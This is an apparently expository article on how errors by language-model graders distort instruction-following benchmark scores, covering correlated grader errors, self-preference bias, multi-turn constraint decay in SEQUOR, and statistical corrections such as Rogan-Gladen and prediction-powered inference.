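If graders made independent errors, a panel would be a cheap way to improve accuracy. Three graders that are each right 85% of the time would reach the right majority verdict 94% of the time. In practice, they tend to make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine models carries about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. A standard formula for correlated measurements shows how this can happen. If $n$ graders' errors have an average correlation of $\rho$, the panel is worth

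$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent graders. Nine graders are worth 2.2 when $\rho$ is about 0.39, and even an unlimited number would be worth only $1/\rho$, or about 2.6.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found a similar pattern when it compared language models with decision models, a cheaper kind of grader. Three language models graded 84 cases that one decision model had gotten wrong with high confidence. They repeated the error in 218 of 252 verdicts, against an expected 121. Ambiguous criteria can't explain all such repeated errors. In another sample, 12 errors came from HealthBench, a medical benchmark, and the physicians who labelled it had been unanimous on 11 of them.

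In RuVerBench, the errors of the three leading commercial graders on research reports were also correlated. They overlapped by an average of 16.1%, whereas the errors of graders that were each wrong 8% of the time, independently of one another, would overlap by about 4% to 8%, depending on how one counts overlap. Most of the errors were still different, so a panel of strong graders should help somewhat.

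Pan and colleagues tested a panel of four graders on 506 human-labelled cases. When all four agreed, they were right 96.6% of the time. Their accuracy on ordinary answers is probably lower, because half of the cases contain answers that GPT-4.1 had edited to break or repair one constraint, and people had confirmed that each edit worked. Answers edited this way should be easier to judge than borderline ones.

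When the four graders disagreed, their majority verdict was right 69.5% of the time, compared with 79.9% for o3 alone. The panel was therefore more useful for finding constraints that were hard to judge than for judging them. A benchmark could accept unanimous verdicts, send the rest to a stronger grader or to people, and check a sample of the unanimous ones for mistakes that all four graders made.

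### Graders that favor their own model family

A grader that passes more of its own violations than those of other models makes its own family look better. Pombal and colleagues measured this with a ratio:

$$\text{self-preference} = \frac{\text{miss rate on the grader's own answers}}{\text{average miss rate on answers from other families}}$$

A lenient grader has a high miss rate on every model's answers, including its own, so leniency alone doesn't raise the ratio above 1. On IFEval, eleven of the twelve graders had a ratio above 1, but the difference from 1 was statistically clear for only two, Gemma 3 27B (1.08) and Qwen3 235B (1.30). GPT-5's ratio was 1.47, with a confidence interval from 0.48 to 2.53. Strong models violate few of IFEval's constraints, so the estimate rests on few cases.

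The bias was much larger on a coding benchmark, where GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to pass its own failed answers as those of unrelated models. GPT-5 graded 97% of these tests correctly, so the ratio is based on few errors. Its failures might also have been harder to spot than a weaker model's. But among answers of similar difficulty, the ratio was still between 7 and 15 in three of four groups.

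On HealthBench, GPT-5 scored its own answers about four points higher, on a 100-point scale, than its general leniency would explain, and Gemma 3 4B scored its own almost eleven points higher. The Llama graders showed no such bias. These figures are less certain than those for IFEval because the reference grades came from a majority vote of five models. The bias was relatively small for criteria about following instructions, which is reassuring for constraint benchmarks.

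Other studies find that graders favor their own answers and those of related models. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude graders tended to give higher scores to other models in their own families. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (November 2026), a study of medical answers, all eight graders ranked their own answers higher than outside graders did. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the effect.

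A grader can favor its own answers without knowing who wrote them. A likely explanation is that a model makes the same mistakes when writing and grading. A model that considers 200 words "brief" when writing an email will probably accept that length when grading one. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of five models from different families reduced the bias without removing it. A simpler option is to use a grader from a family that isn't in the comparison, but this is difficult when a benchmark covers all the leading developers.

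Self-preference could distort RealInstruct's results, because GPT-4-Turbo grades GPT-4. As an invented example, suppose that GPT-4 and a rival each violate 15% of their constraints and that the grader misses 40% of the rival's violations. With a self-preference ratio of 1.3, it would miss 1.3 times as large a share of GPT-4's violations, or 52%. If it raised no false alarms, the measured violation rates would be 9.0% for the rival and 7.2% for GPT-4, although the true rate is 15% for both.

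## How often models miss at least one constraint

### RealInstruct

In 2024, GPT-4 satisfied 91.9% of the constraints in RealInstruct but missed at least one constraint in 21.2% of the requests (64 of 302). Ferraz and colleagues also tested four weaker models, and GPT-4-Turbo graded all the answers.

| Model | Constraints satisfied (%) | Requests fully satisfied (%) | Requests with at least one miss (%) |
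|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 91.9 | 78.8 | 21.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 87.8 | 75.2 | 24.8 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 84.0 | 73.8 | 26.2 |
| Zephyr 7B | 84.7 | 70.5 | 29.5 |
| Vicuna 7B | 77.8 | 61.3 | 38.7 |

All five models date from 2023 or early 2024, so these figures don't describe current assistants. The sample is also small, with a margin of error of about 4.6 points, so GPT-4's failure rate on a much larger set of similar requests could be between 17% and 26%.

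GPT-4 failed 64 requests and Mistral 7B failed 75, so GPT-4 leads by only 11. Both models answered the same requests, so whether this lead is statistically significant depends on how many requests only one of them failed. If both models failed $x$ of the same requests, that number is $139 - 2x$. At the usual 5% level, a lead of 11 is significant only if it exceeds $1.96\sqrt{139 - 2x}$, which requires $x$ to be at least 54. Mistral would have to have failed at least 54 of the 64 requests that GPT-4 failed, which seems unlikely for two such different models.

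The gap in constraints satisfied, about 43 out of 1,055, is better evidence that GPT-4 was the stronger model. But GPT-4-Turbo may have inflated the gap by favoring GPT-4's answers.

Reminding the models to follow the constraints didn't reliably help. When the researchers added "Make sure to follow all the provided constraints" to each request, Mistral's share of fully satisfied requests rose from 75.2% to 76.8%, but Zephyr's fell from 70.5% to 69.5% and Vicuna's from 61.3% to 57.6%.

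### Several misses in one answer

Because one miss fails a whole request, the gap between the two scores depends on whether misses are spread over many answers or concentrated in a few. RealInstruct's requests have 3.5 constraints on average. If GPT-4 met each constraint independently with probability 0.919, it would fully satisfy an average request with probability $0.919^{3.5}$, or about 74%. It actually satisfied 78.8% of requests in full, which suggests that its misses clustered in the same answers more often than they would by chance.

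This evidence is weak for GPT-4. The calculation treats every request as having 3.5 constraints, but the actual number varies, which by itself raises the expected score. For example, if half the requests had one constraint and half had six, the average would still be 3.5, but the expected score would be 76%. The remaining gap of about three points is within sampling error.

The evidence is much stronger for the other models, as the next table shows. Its last column divides the number of violated constraints by the number of failed requests.

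| Model | Expected if misses were independent (%) | Observed (%) | Misses per failed request |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 74 | 78.8 | 1.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 63 | 75.2 | 1.7 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 54 | 73.8 | 2.1 |
| Zephyr 7B | 56 | 70.5 | 1.8 |
| Vicuna 7B | 42 | 61.3 | 2.0 |

GPT-3.5-Turbo satisfied slightly fewer constraints than Zephyr but fully satisfied more requests, because its misses were concentrated in fewer requests. When it failed a request, it typically missed two constraints.

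Some of this clustering must be real, because a model that misunderstands a request or refuses to answer will probably miss several constraints. But some of it comes from the grading prompt's rule that an answer fails every constraint if it doesn't perform the main task. Weaker models presumably fail to perform the main task more often, which would fit the pattern in the table.

### Whether the models could have done better

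RealInstruct contains some impossible requests, but they probably account for only a minority of the failures. In one experiment, Mistral 7B revised each answer up to ten times, using feedback from GPT-4-Turbo on which constraints it had missed. Its failure rate fell from 23.2% (with the reminder) to 6.3%, and Vicuna's fell from 42.4% to 8.3%. In another experiment, Mistral got no feedback but generated up to ten new answers to each request under varying settings. At least one of them passed for 92.8% of the requests.

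These results are somewhat inflated because the same grader, GPT-4-Turbo, chose the answers and scored them, so every extra attempt gave it another chance to pass a bad answer by mistake. Still, they suggest that a small model could write an acceptable answer to most of the requests it had failed. It lacked a way to tell which of its answers were acceptable. When Mistral had to find its own violations, revising didn't help (75.2%, compared with 76.8% for its first answers).

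### WildIFEval

WildIFEval found similar results with newer models and many more requests. Lior and colleagues tested 14 models from five families, ranging from 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Strong models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B missed at least one constraint in 25% to 30% of the tasks. Larger models did better than smaller ones in the same family, except that Llama 3.3 70B beat the older Llama 3.1 405B.

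With 7,523 tasks, the sampling error is only about one percentage point, so the main uncertainty is in the grading. The researchers preferred GPT-4o as the grader, but it was too expensive to use for the whole benchmark. They used it to grade 500 tasks and compared its verdicts with those of three open models, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. DeepSeek-V3 matched GPT-4o most closely in both verdicts and confidence, so they used it to grade all the tasks.

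This procedure finds the grader that agrees most with GPT-4o, which may not be the one that agrees most with people. Any violation that both models tend to overlook counts in DeepSeek-V3's favor. DeepSeek-V3 also graded without reasoning first. It received one constraint at a time as a yes/no question, and the researchers compared the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no" as the next word. In later tests, graders that reasoned before giving a verdict were considerably more accurate.

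DeepSeek-V3 was also the top-scoring model, so it may have favored its own answers. However, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B also ranked it first on the 500-task subset. The Llama and Qwen rankings are especially persuasive because each model placed a competitor above itself. Self-preference therefore doesn't explain DeepSeek-V3's first place, but it could still have raised its score by a few points.

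The two benchmarks differ too much to show that models got worse between 2024 and 2025. WildIFEval's tasks have slightly fewer constraints on average (3.25), but no one corrected its constraint lists by hand, and it includes some jailbreaks, which a model may rightly refuse. Lior and colleagues also limited answers to 1,000 tokens, or roughly 750 words, so even a capable model would fail a task that required a 2,000-word essay.

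### The number of constraints

In WildIFEval, models fully satisfy a smaller share of tasks as the number of constraints grows, but the average share of constraints they satisfy stays about the same. Lior and colleagues conclude that long lists are hard because the model has to meet every item, not because extra constraints make it worse at each one.

Refusals of jailbreak prompts seem to explain little of the fall in fully satisfied tasks. If they were frequent, the share of individual constraints satisfied would also fall as lists get longer, but it stays flat.

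Both conclusions are hard to draw because short and long lists come from different users with different requests. Someone who sets eight constraints may mostly be listing topics to cover, like the user with eleven questions about toasters, and models cover requested topics more reliably than they meet word counts. If long lists contain easier constraints, the average could stay flat even if each extra constraint makes the others harder to meet.

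Experiments in which researchers set the number of constraints avoid this problem, although they use constructed requests. Xu and colleagues found that each added constraint lowered models' pass rates by a similar proportion, as one would expect if constraints mainly add chances to fail. Goldstein and colleagues tested whether constraints on one section of a document are harder to meet when other sections have constraints too. The extra constraints had only a mild effect on the leading 2026 models, but smaller models kept getting worse as the number rose. Lior and colleagues' conclusion may therefore fit strong models better than weak ones.

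### Which constraints models miss

In WildIFEval, models generally had the most trouble with length constraints, followed by format and structure. They did best on constraints about focus or emphasis, such as concentrating on the economic effects of a policy. The Qwen models had more trouble than other models with style and playing a role.

Lior and colleagues then read the cases that most models had failed. The majority were about length, and many of these required an exact number of words, syllables or characters, for example a script of 300 words. Other cases combined several conditions in one constraint, such as a data structure with a particular format and set of entries.

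Ferraz and colleagues found a similar pattern when they read the failed answers in RealInstruct. Models often struggled with numbers, negations (such as "no hashtags") and long requests with many constraints. In their classification, only about one in nine of RealInstruct's constraints is a word limit (2.7%), another numeric limit (3.2%) or a negation (5.3%). The largest named category, at 26.4%, is to include something in the answer.

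The ranking of constraint types in WildIFEval is less certain than it looks, because it depends on how well DeepSeek-V3 grades each type. A language model that judges a word count without counting can easily be wrong in either direction. A strict grader might also reject a 96-word answer to a request for "a 100 words summary", though most people would accept it. For focus and emphasis, the grader is more likely to be too lenient, because almost any answer on the subject can seem good enough. Some of the gap between length constraints and those on focus and emphasis could therefore come from the grader.

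The limit of 1,000 tokens also makes length constraints look harder, but only when users wanted long texts. A 300-word script fits easily. Since Lior and colleagues released the models' answers, anyone could recheck the length constraints with a program that counts words. If length remained the hardest type, the finding would no longer depend on DeepSeek-V3.

### Constraints in long conversations

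RealInstruct and WildIFEval test one answer to one message, but many people set a rule at the start of a conversation and expect the assistant to keep following it. In May 2026, Canaverde and colleagues tested whether models do this with SEQUOR, which places constraints from real chats in simulated conversations of 50 turns (a turn is one user message and its reply).

A Qwen3 model extracted constraints from the users' messages in LMSYS-Chat-1M, including messages later in a conversation. The researchers kept only constraints on language, style, format and number, and left out those about content. Three open models then filtered the list by considering each constraint with 100 different tasks. To stay in, a constraint had to pass three tests in at least 70% of cases:

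- It had to make sense for the task. "Answer in at most 100 words" does, but a demand for a Python function doesn't suit most questions.
- Models had to violate it when nobody mentioned it. This removed constraints such as "Answer in proper English".
- The three graders had to agree on whether an answer satisfied it. This removed constraints such as "Write a creative response".

This left 1,446 constraints, among them "All responses must be snarky" and "Don't use any pronouns".

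For another part of the benchmark, a model invented a day's activities for each of 200 fictional people and wrote 50 questions that each person might ask an assistant that day. The researchers then added constraints at random, in five kinds of conversation. In the first two kinds, either one or three constraints apply throughout. In the third, the user replaces the constraint every five or ten turns. In the fourth, the user adds a constraint at those intervals until there are three. The fifth mixes additions and replacements at irregular points. A reply counts as successful only if it satisfies every constraint in force at that turn.

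The constraints in SEQUOR are therefore real, but the combinations and the conversations are not. For example, one combination requires the model to reply in Hindi, write in the first person and write a single paragraph. The person who asked for a snarky reply may have wanted only one, while SEQUOR requires 50. The filters also remove many of the constraints that models meet most easily, including requests to cover certain topics, which are common in RealInstruct. Models should therefore fail more often on SEQUOR than in ordinary conversations of the same length.

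### How SEQUOR tested its graders

To choose a grader, Canaverde and colleagues paired 500 constraints with 500 tasks. For each pair, they had Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.2 each write one answer that followed the constraint and one that broke it. They checked some of the answers by hand. Four open models then judged whether each answer satisfied its constraint. The table shows the percentage of correct judgments.

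| Grader | Answers meant to satisfy the constraint | Answers meant to violate it | All answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B, without reasoning mode | 84.9 | 98.1 | 91.5 |
| Qwen3 235B, with reasoning mode | 87.9 | 98.4 | 93.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.3 | 98.8 | 93.6 |
| GLM-4.7 | 91.1 | 98.6 | 94.9 |

GLM-4.7 did best, but the researchers used gpt-oss-120b because it was more efficient and nearly as accurate.

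This pattern is the reverse of the one in *IF-RewardBench*, where graders missed many violations and raised few false alarms, probably because deliberate violations are easy to spot. A model told to break a 100-word limit might write 400 words, while one that tries to keep to the limit and fails might write 110. The test therefore provides little evidence about how often gpt-oss-120b misses accidental violations. The 11.5% of supposedly good answers that the grader rejected are also hard to interpret, because some may have broken the constraint despite the instruction to follow it.

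### How accuracy falls over 50 turns

Canaverde and colleagues tested ten open models and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which did best overall. The table shows how many percentage points the share of successful replies fell between the first turn and the fiftieth.

| Constraints in force | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Average of all 11 models |
|---|---|---|
| One throughout | 10.5 | 26.1 |
| Three throughout | 24.4 | 37.5 |
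| One, replaced every 10 turns | 11.5 | 22.7 |
| One at first, rising to three by turn 21 | 40.0 | 65.4 |
| Irregular additions and replacements | 9.0 | 27.2 |

The paper's abstract reports drops of more than 11%, 40% and 9%, which are close to Gemini's results. A typical model in the test did much worse than Gemini. Gemma 3 4B, the weakest, lost 54.5 points with a single constraint. Each kind of conversation has only 200 examples, so small differences between models could be due to chance, but drops of 25 points or more are far too large for that.

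The fourth row exaggerates the effect of conversation length, because the model has one constraint to follow at the start and three at the end. It is fairer to compare conversations at the same turn, when both have three constraints. When the user added one constraint every five turns, the third arrived at turn 11, and from then on models did worse than when they had received all three at the beginning. Spreading constraints over a conversation therefore seems to make them harder to follow, perhaps because the model has to combine instructions from several places.

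Replacing a constraint brought accuracy back to about its first-turn level, even after 40 turns. This suggests that models can still follow a new constraint late in a conversation but have trouble keeping to an old one. Accuracy also fell in the irregular conversations, where the user had stated every active constraint within the previous 15 turns, so the models weren't simply running out of room for the conversation.

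In shorter conversations, of four to ten turns, Xu and colleagues detected no effect of length, and models violated early constraints no more often than recent ones. The two results could both be right if the decline takes more than ten turns to become noticeable, but the benchmarks also use different constraints. In addition, another model wrote the earlier replies in ComplexIF, whereas in SEQUOR the tested model is given its own. A model that has already dropped a rule may follow the pattern of its last few replies.

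SEQUOR's simulated users never complain when a model stops following a rule. A real user who had asked for short answers would probably repeat the request long before turn 50. The drops are best understood as what happens without such reminders.

SEQUOR also allows a rough comparison with single requests. At turn 50, Gemini satisfied all three constraints in fewer than 60% of conversations. Its accuracy had fallen by 24.4 points, so it must have started below 85%, missing at least one constraint in more than 15% of its first replies. The grader may have wrongly marked some constraints as missed. This is one of the few figures for a 2026 model with constraints from real users, although the users didn't choose these combinations.

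### The newest models

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published scores for the leading late-2026 models on RealInstruct, WildIFEval or SEQUOR. The most recent commercial model tested on any of them is Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a small model from March 2026 built for speed. Current models probably fail less often than GPT-4 did in 2024, but nobody appears to have measured how often they fail on requests that people typed for their own purposes.

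The closest recent results come from one company's internal software. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Russian firm T-Tech moved requests from more than 200 internal applications to a single model. Failures to follow instructions or formatting requirements made up 37.9% of the errors found in the existing system.

T-Tech built a test from its logged traffic. Programs checked the constraints, and a language model gave a second, more lenient score. T-Tech's model scored 0.85, and the much larger Qwen3 235B scored 0.83. Qwen3 32B, which T-Tech developed its model from, scored 0.67 when it answered without reasoning first and 0.79 when it reasoned.

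These scores are hard to compare with RealInstruct's. Tsymboi and colleagues used requests in Russian, many of them from templates that developers wrote, in which only a few details change. They also don't specify in their main results whether 0.85 is a share of requests or of constraints. If it is a share of requests, the model missed at least one constraint in 15% of them. If it is a share of constraints, and misses are independent, the model would miss at least one constraint in 39% of requests with three constraints. They tested only Qwen3 models, so the results also leave out the assistants that most people use.

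## How grader errors change the reported failure rate

GPT-4's reported failure rate of 21.2% on RealInstruct is calculated from GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts, including the wrong ones. Missed violations lower the reported rate, and false alarms raise it. Models satisfy most constraints, so a grader has many more chances to raise a false alarm than to miss a violation. Even a low false-alarm rate can therefore produce a large share of the reported failures.

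### The grader's two error rates

Ferraz and colleagues don't report GPT-4-Turbo's miss rate or false-alarm rate, but both can be estimated from the F1 scores in their EvalJudge test. Those scores imply about 121 wrong verdicts ($E$), as the earlier calculation showed. Rearranging the same formula gives $T_v$, the number of violations the grader caught, from $F_v$, its F1 on violations:

$$T_v = \frac{F_v\,E}{2(1-F_v)} = \frac{0.655 \times 121}{2 \times 0.345} \approx 115$$

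The reference labels contain 183 violations, so the grader missed about 68. The other 53 wrong verdicts were false alarms.

| | Grader: satisfied | Grader: violated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference: satisfied | 746 | 53 | 799 |
| Reference: violated | 68 | 115 | 183 |
| Total | 814 | 168 | 982 |

The miss rate is therefore 68/183, or 37%, and the false-alarm rate is 53/799, or 6.6%. The published scores are rounded, but only two other pairs of counts fit them (67 misses with 55 false alarms, and 69 misses with 51 false alarms).

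The paper's other figures agree with these counts. The table gives a kappa of 0.58, the same value Ferraz and colleagues report for this grader and the reference labels. In the table, the grader marked 17.1% of the constraints as violated. EvalJudge's answers come from Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. In the main RealInstruct results, the same grader marked 12.2% of constraints as violated for Mistral and 22.2% for Vicuna, an average of 17.2%.

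In the reference labels, 18.6% of the constraints are violated. The grader's total was only 1.5 percentage points too low because its missed violations and false alarms nearly cancelled out. They would not cancel for a model that violates far fewer constraints, since the grader would have few violations to miss but just as many chances to raise a false alarm.

### What a faultless model would score

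If a model satisfied every constraint in RealInstruct but the grader wrongly failed 6.6% of them, independently of one another, an average request with 3.5 constraints would pass with probability $0.934^{3.5}$, or 79%. The model would appear to fail 21% of requests, almost exactly the rate reported for GPT-4.

GPT-4 did make mistakes, such as putting hashtags in the Twitter post. But if these error rates apply to its answers, its instruction-level score is no worse than a perfect model would get. The difference is slightly larger at the constraint level, where the grader marked 8.1% of GPT-4's constraints as violated and would mark 6.6% of a perfect model's.

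The 21% could be anywhere from 16% to 26%, because the false-alarm rate was measured on only 799 satisfied constraints and has a margin of error of about 1.7 points. The assumption that false alarms are independent matters even more. At a false-alarm rate of 6.6%, an average request would get 0.23 false alarms. If no answer got more than one, the faultless model would appear to fail 23% of requests. If the grader always failed either every constraint in an answer or none, the model would appear to fail about 7%.

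False alarms probably cluster to some extent, because a grader that wrongly decides an answer doesn't perform the main task will fail it on every constraint. GPT-4's failed requests averaged 1.3 violation verdicts each. If false alarms clustered to the same degree, the faultless model would fail about 18% of requests.

The next table shows how quickly independent false alarms add up. Each entry is the share of requests that a faultless model would appear to fail.

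| False-alarm rate | 1 constraint | 3.5 constraints | 8 constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 3% | 8% |
| 2% | 2% | 7% | 15% |
| 5% | 5% | 16% | 34% |
| 6.6% | 7% | 21% | 42% |

A grader would need a false-alarm rate below about 1.5% to keep a faultless model's reported failure rate below 5% on requests like RealInstruct's. In WildIFEval, models fully satisfied fewer tasks as the lists of constraints got longer. The table suggests that false alarms could explain part of this decline, since they would cause a similar one even if the models never made a mistake.

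Misses lower the reported failure rate. An answer with one real violation passes if the grader misses the violation and raises no false alarm on the other constraints. For an average request, the probability of this is $0.37 \times 0.934^{2.5}$, or about 31%. So even if false alarms and misses offset each other and the overall rate were right, many individual answers would be misclassified.

### The Rogan-Gladen correction

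Epidemiologists have the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Their standard correction is the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which dates from 1978. Suppose a model violates a share $v$ of its constraints, and the grader has miss rate $m$ and false-alarm rate $a$. The share that the grader marks as violated is then

$$\hat{v} = v(1-m) + (1-v)a$$

Solving for $v$ gives the correction:

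$$v = \frac{\hat{v} - a}{1 - m - a}$$

The denominator is called Youden's $J$. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for a grader that is equally likely to mark a constraint as violated whether or not it was. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* explains that the formula fails when $J$ is 0 because such a test contains no information about the true rate. GPT-4-Turbo's $J$ on EvalJudge is 0.56.

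For GPT-4, the correction gives $(0.081 - 0.0663)/0.562$, or about 2.6% of constraints violated. The next table shows the corrected rates for all five models in RealInstruct.

| Model | Marked as violated (%) | Corrected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.1 | 2.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 12.2 | 9.9 |
| Zephyr 7B | 15.3 | 15.4 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 16.0 | 16.7 |
| Vicuna 7B | 22.2 | 27.7 |

The correction lowers the rates of the better models and raises those of the worse ones. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives the point at which the bias changes direction. This is a true violation rate of $a/(a+m)$, or about 15% with EvalJudge's error rates. The grader makes models below that rate look worse than they are and models above it look better. It also shrinks differences between models to 56% of their true size, so the correction increases GPT-4's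 lead over Vicuna from 14 points to 25.

Lee and colleagues also give a formula for the uncertainty of a corrected rate that accounts for uncertainty in the grader's error rates. For GPT-4, the 95% interval runs from 0 to about 7%. Rounding in the published F1 scores also affects the corrected rate, because three pairs of counts fit the rounded scores and give rates from 2.2% to 3.1%.

The share of failed requests is even harder to correct. If GPT-4 violated 2.6% of constraints independently, it would fail about 9% of requests. But correcting the 21.2% directly, with the instruction-level error rates estimated above (31% and 21%), gives a true failure rate of about zero. The two results differ because both assume independence, and GPT-4's violation verdicts cluster more than they would if they were independent. Ferraz and colleagues could avoid the assumption by using EvalJudge's labels to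 measure how often the grader misjudges whole answers.

### Whether the error rates apply to GPT-4

The bigger problem is that the grader's error rates were measured on answers from two 7B models. A stronger model's answers might cause fewer false alarms, because clear answers make it easier to see that a constraint is satisfied. But its violations could also be harder to spot, and GPT-4-Turbo may favor GPT-4's answers.

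The next table gives GPT-4's corrected violation rate under these possibilities. In the last column, the miss rate is 1.3 times as high, as in the earlier example of self-preference.

| False-alarm rate on GPT-4's answers | Miss rate 37% | Miss rate 48% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12.9% | 15.7% |
| 3% | 8.5% | 10.5% |
| 6.6% | 2.6% | 3.3% |

The false-alarm rate affects the corrected failure rate most. If it were 3% on GPT-4's answers, the corrected rate would be close to the reported 8.1%, and if it were zero, GPT-4 would violate more constraints than reported. EvalJudge provides no way to tell which of these rows is correct.

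A grader's error rates can vary a lot depending on which model it grades. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on questions from MMLU-Pro, an exam benchmark with known answers. When Mistral Large graded the biology answers, its $J$ was 0.38 for Qwen and only 0.09 for Gemma. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but the grader's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. A Rogan-Gladen correction that used the same error rates for both models widened that gap to 33 points, and its confidence interval excluded the true difference.

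Biology was an extreme case because its grader was much worse than GPT-4-Turbo was on EvalJudge. The mathematics questions are a closer comparison, with $J$ between 0.40 and 0.67. On these questions, the two models were practically tied, and the grader's error rates were not clearly different between them. The shared correction still put Gemma 5.7 or 8.9 points behind, depending on the grader, and both intervals excluded zero. Grading exam answers differs from checking constraints, but this result is a good reason not to trust the details of the corrected ranking of RealInstruct's models.

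Fiedler recommends reporting the grader's two error rates and $J$ separately for each model, with confidence intervals. If $J$ clearly differs between two models, they can't share a correction. The mathematics results show that a shared correction can be unsafe even when there is no clear difference.

### Repairing the estimate with human labels

A more reliable approach is to have people label a random sample of the answers by the model under test. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a general method for combining a small set of human labels with a large set of model verdicts. It starts from the grader's average on the large set and adjusts it by the grader's average error on the labelled sample:

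$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(g_j - h_j)$$

Here $g$ is the grader's verdict (1 for a fail, 0 for a pass), $h$ is the human verdict, $N$ is the number of answers with only a grader's verdict, and $n$ is the number that people also labelled.

In an invented example, the grader fails 21.2% of a model's answers. People label 100 other answers from the same model and fail 14 of them, while the grader fails 21. The grader's rate is 7 points too high on this sample, and subtracting 7 points from 21.2% gives a corrected failure rate of 14.2%. This correction requires no assumption about independent errors or about other models, because people labelled whole answers from the model being tested.

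The corrected rate is unbiased but can be imprecise. Suppose people and the grader agreed on only nine of the failed answers, and so disagreed on 17 answers in total. The margin of error would then be 8.0 points, even with unlimited grader verdicts. The 100 human labels alone would give a margin of 6.8 points, so adding the grader would make the estimate less precise.

*PPI++* (2023) solves this by choosing how much weight to give the grader. With a weight $\lambda$, the estimate becomes

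$$\hat{\theta}_\lambda = \bar{h} + \lambda(\bar{g}_{\text{all}} - \bar{g}_{\text{labelled}})$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the human average and the two $\bar{g}$ terms are the grader's averages on the large set and the labelled sample. A weight of 0 ignores the grader, and a weight of 1 gives the original method. In the example, the best weight is about 0.37, which reduces the margin to 6.1 points. A bad grader then gets a weight near zero. As *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) puts it, poor predictions fail to improve efficiency but don't compromise validity.

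This guarantee requires a labelled sample that represents the answers being scored. Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference becomes biased if the share of failures in the labelled sample differs from that in the full set, for example because researchers deliberately picked difficult cases. The Rogan-Gladen correction still works in that case, provided the grader's two error rates stay the same. Labs may therefore be tempted to label one set of answers and reuse the error rates for every new model, a practice that failed in Fiedler's tests. When Fiedler gave each model its own labels and used PPI++, the mathematics estimates came within about a point of the truth. The biology estimates had the right sign but were about three times too large.

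### How many labels a grader can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved a limit on what any such method can achieve. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the grader's verdicts and the true ones, a sample of human labels combined with unlimited grader verdicts is worth at most

$$\tau = \frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

times as many human labels alone. This covers every unbiased method that draws its human labels at random and treats the grader as a black box.

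They then showed that $\rho^2$ is at most 0.5 when the grader is right no more often than the tested model succeeds at its task. Such a grader can reduce the number of human labels needed by at most half.

The EvalJudge counts derived above give a $\rho^2$ of 0.34, so GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts could make 100 human labels as informative as about 150. For GPT-4's answers, assuming the same error rates and a true violation rate of 2.6%, $\rho^2$ falls to 0.11, and 100 labels would be as informative as about 112. The grader is less useful for a strong model because most of the violations it reports are false alarms, about four in five for GPT-4 at these rates. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives an equivalent rule of thumb, that the number of labels needed falls by about $R^2$ (here the same as $\rho^2$), which is 34% for the EvalJudge answers and 11% for GPT-4's.

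Dorner and colleagues found similarly small savings in practice when they used strong models to grade answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and MT-Bench, a chat benchmark with expert ratings. The factor stayed below two except when leading models graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the grader's probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts helped somewhat.

The limit of two doesn't apply when grading is much easier than the task. If the grader makes half as many mistakes as the tested model, for example, the limit rises to four. Checking a constraint can be much easier than satisfying it, particularly if the grader can run a program. Writing a good story in exactly 300 words takes skill, but a program can easily count the words. The grader's advantage is less obvious for tone and style, and it shrinks as the tested models improve. A grader that is right 95% of the time makes half as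 many mistakes as a model that satisfies 90% of its constraints, but more mistakes than a model that satisfies 97%.

High agreement with people doesn't guarantee an accurate score. Dorner and colleagues show that a grader with agreement rate $r$ can overstate or understate a model's average score by as much as $1-r$. If two models differ by a couple of percentage points, the grader could rank them in the wrong order unless it agrees with people more than about 99% of the time on each model.

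Lee and colleagues asked when a grader with a Rogan-Gladen correction beats using the same human labels to grade the tested model's answers directly. If the grader is equally accurate on satisfied and violated constraints, their formula requires about 93% accuracy for a model that satisfies 90% of constraints, and about 97% for one that satisfies 97%. None of the seven graders they checked against this requirement met it on Chatbot Arena comparisons, but GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier set.

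GPT-4-Turbo falls well short of this on RealInstruct. The 982 labels in EvalJudge give GPT-4's corrected violation rate a margin of error of about 4 points. If the researchers had instead labelled 982 constraints in GPT-4's own answers and found 2.6% violated, the margin would have been about 1 point, without any assumptions about the grader. For a headline claim about one strong model, labelling its answers directly would have been a better use of the annotation work. A grader is more useful for comparing many versions of a model during development, when nobody can pay for new labels each time.

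### When a grader may replace an annotator

The alternative annotator test by Calderon and colleagues, mentioned earlier, compares a model with each annotator in turn. Let $\rho_h$ be the share of examples on which that person agrees with the others at least as well as the model does, and $\rho_f$ the share on which the model does at least as well as the person. (These are unrelated to the correlation above.) The model beats that annotator if a statistical test shows that

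$$\rho_f > \rho_h - \varepsilon$$

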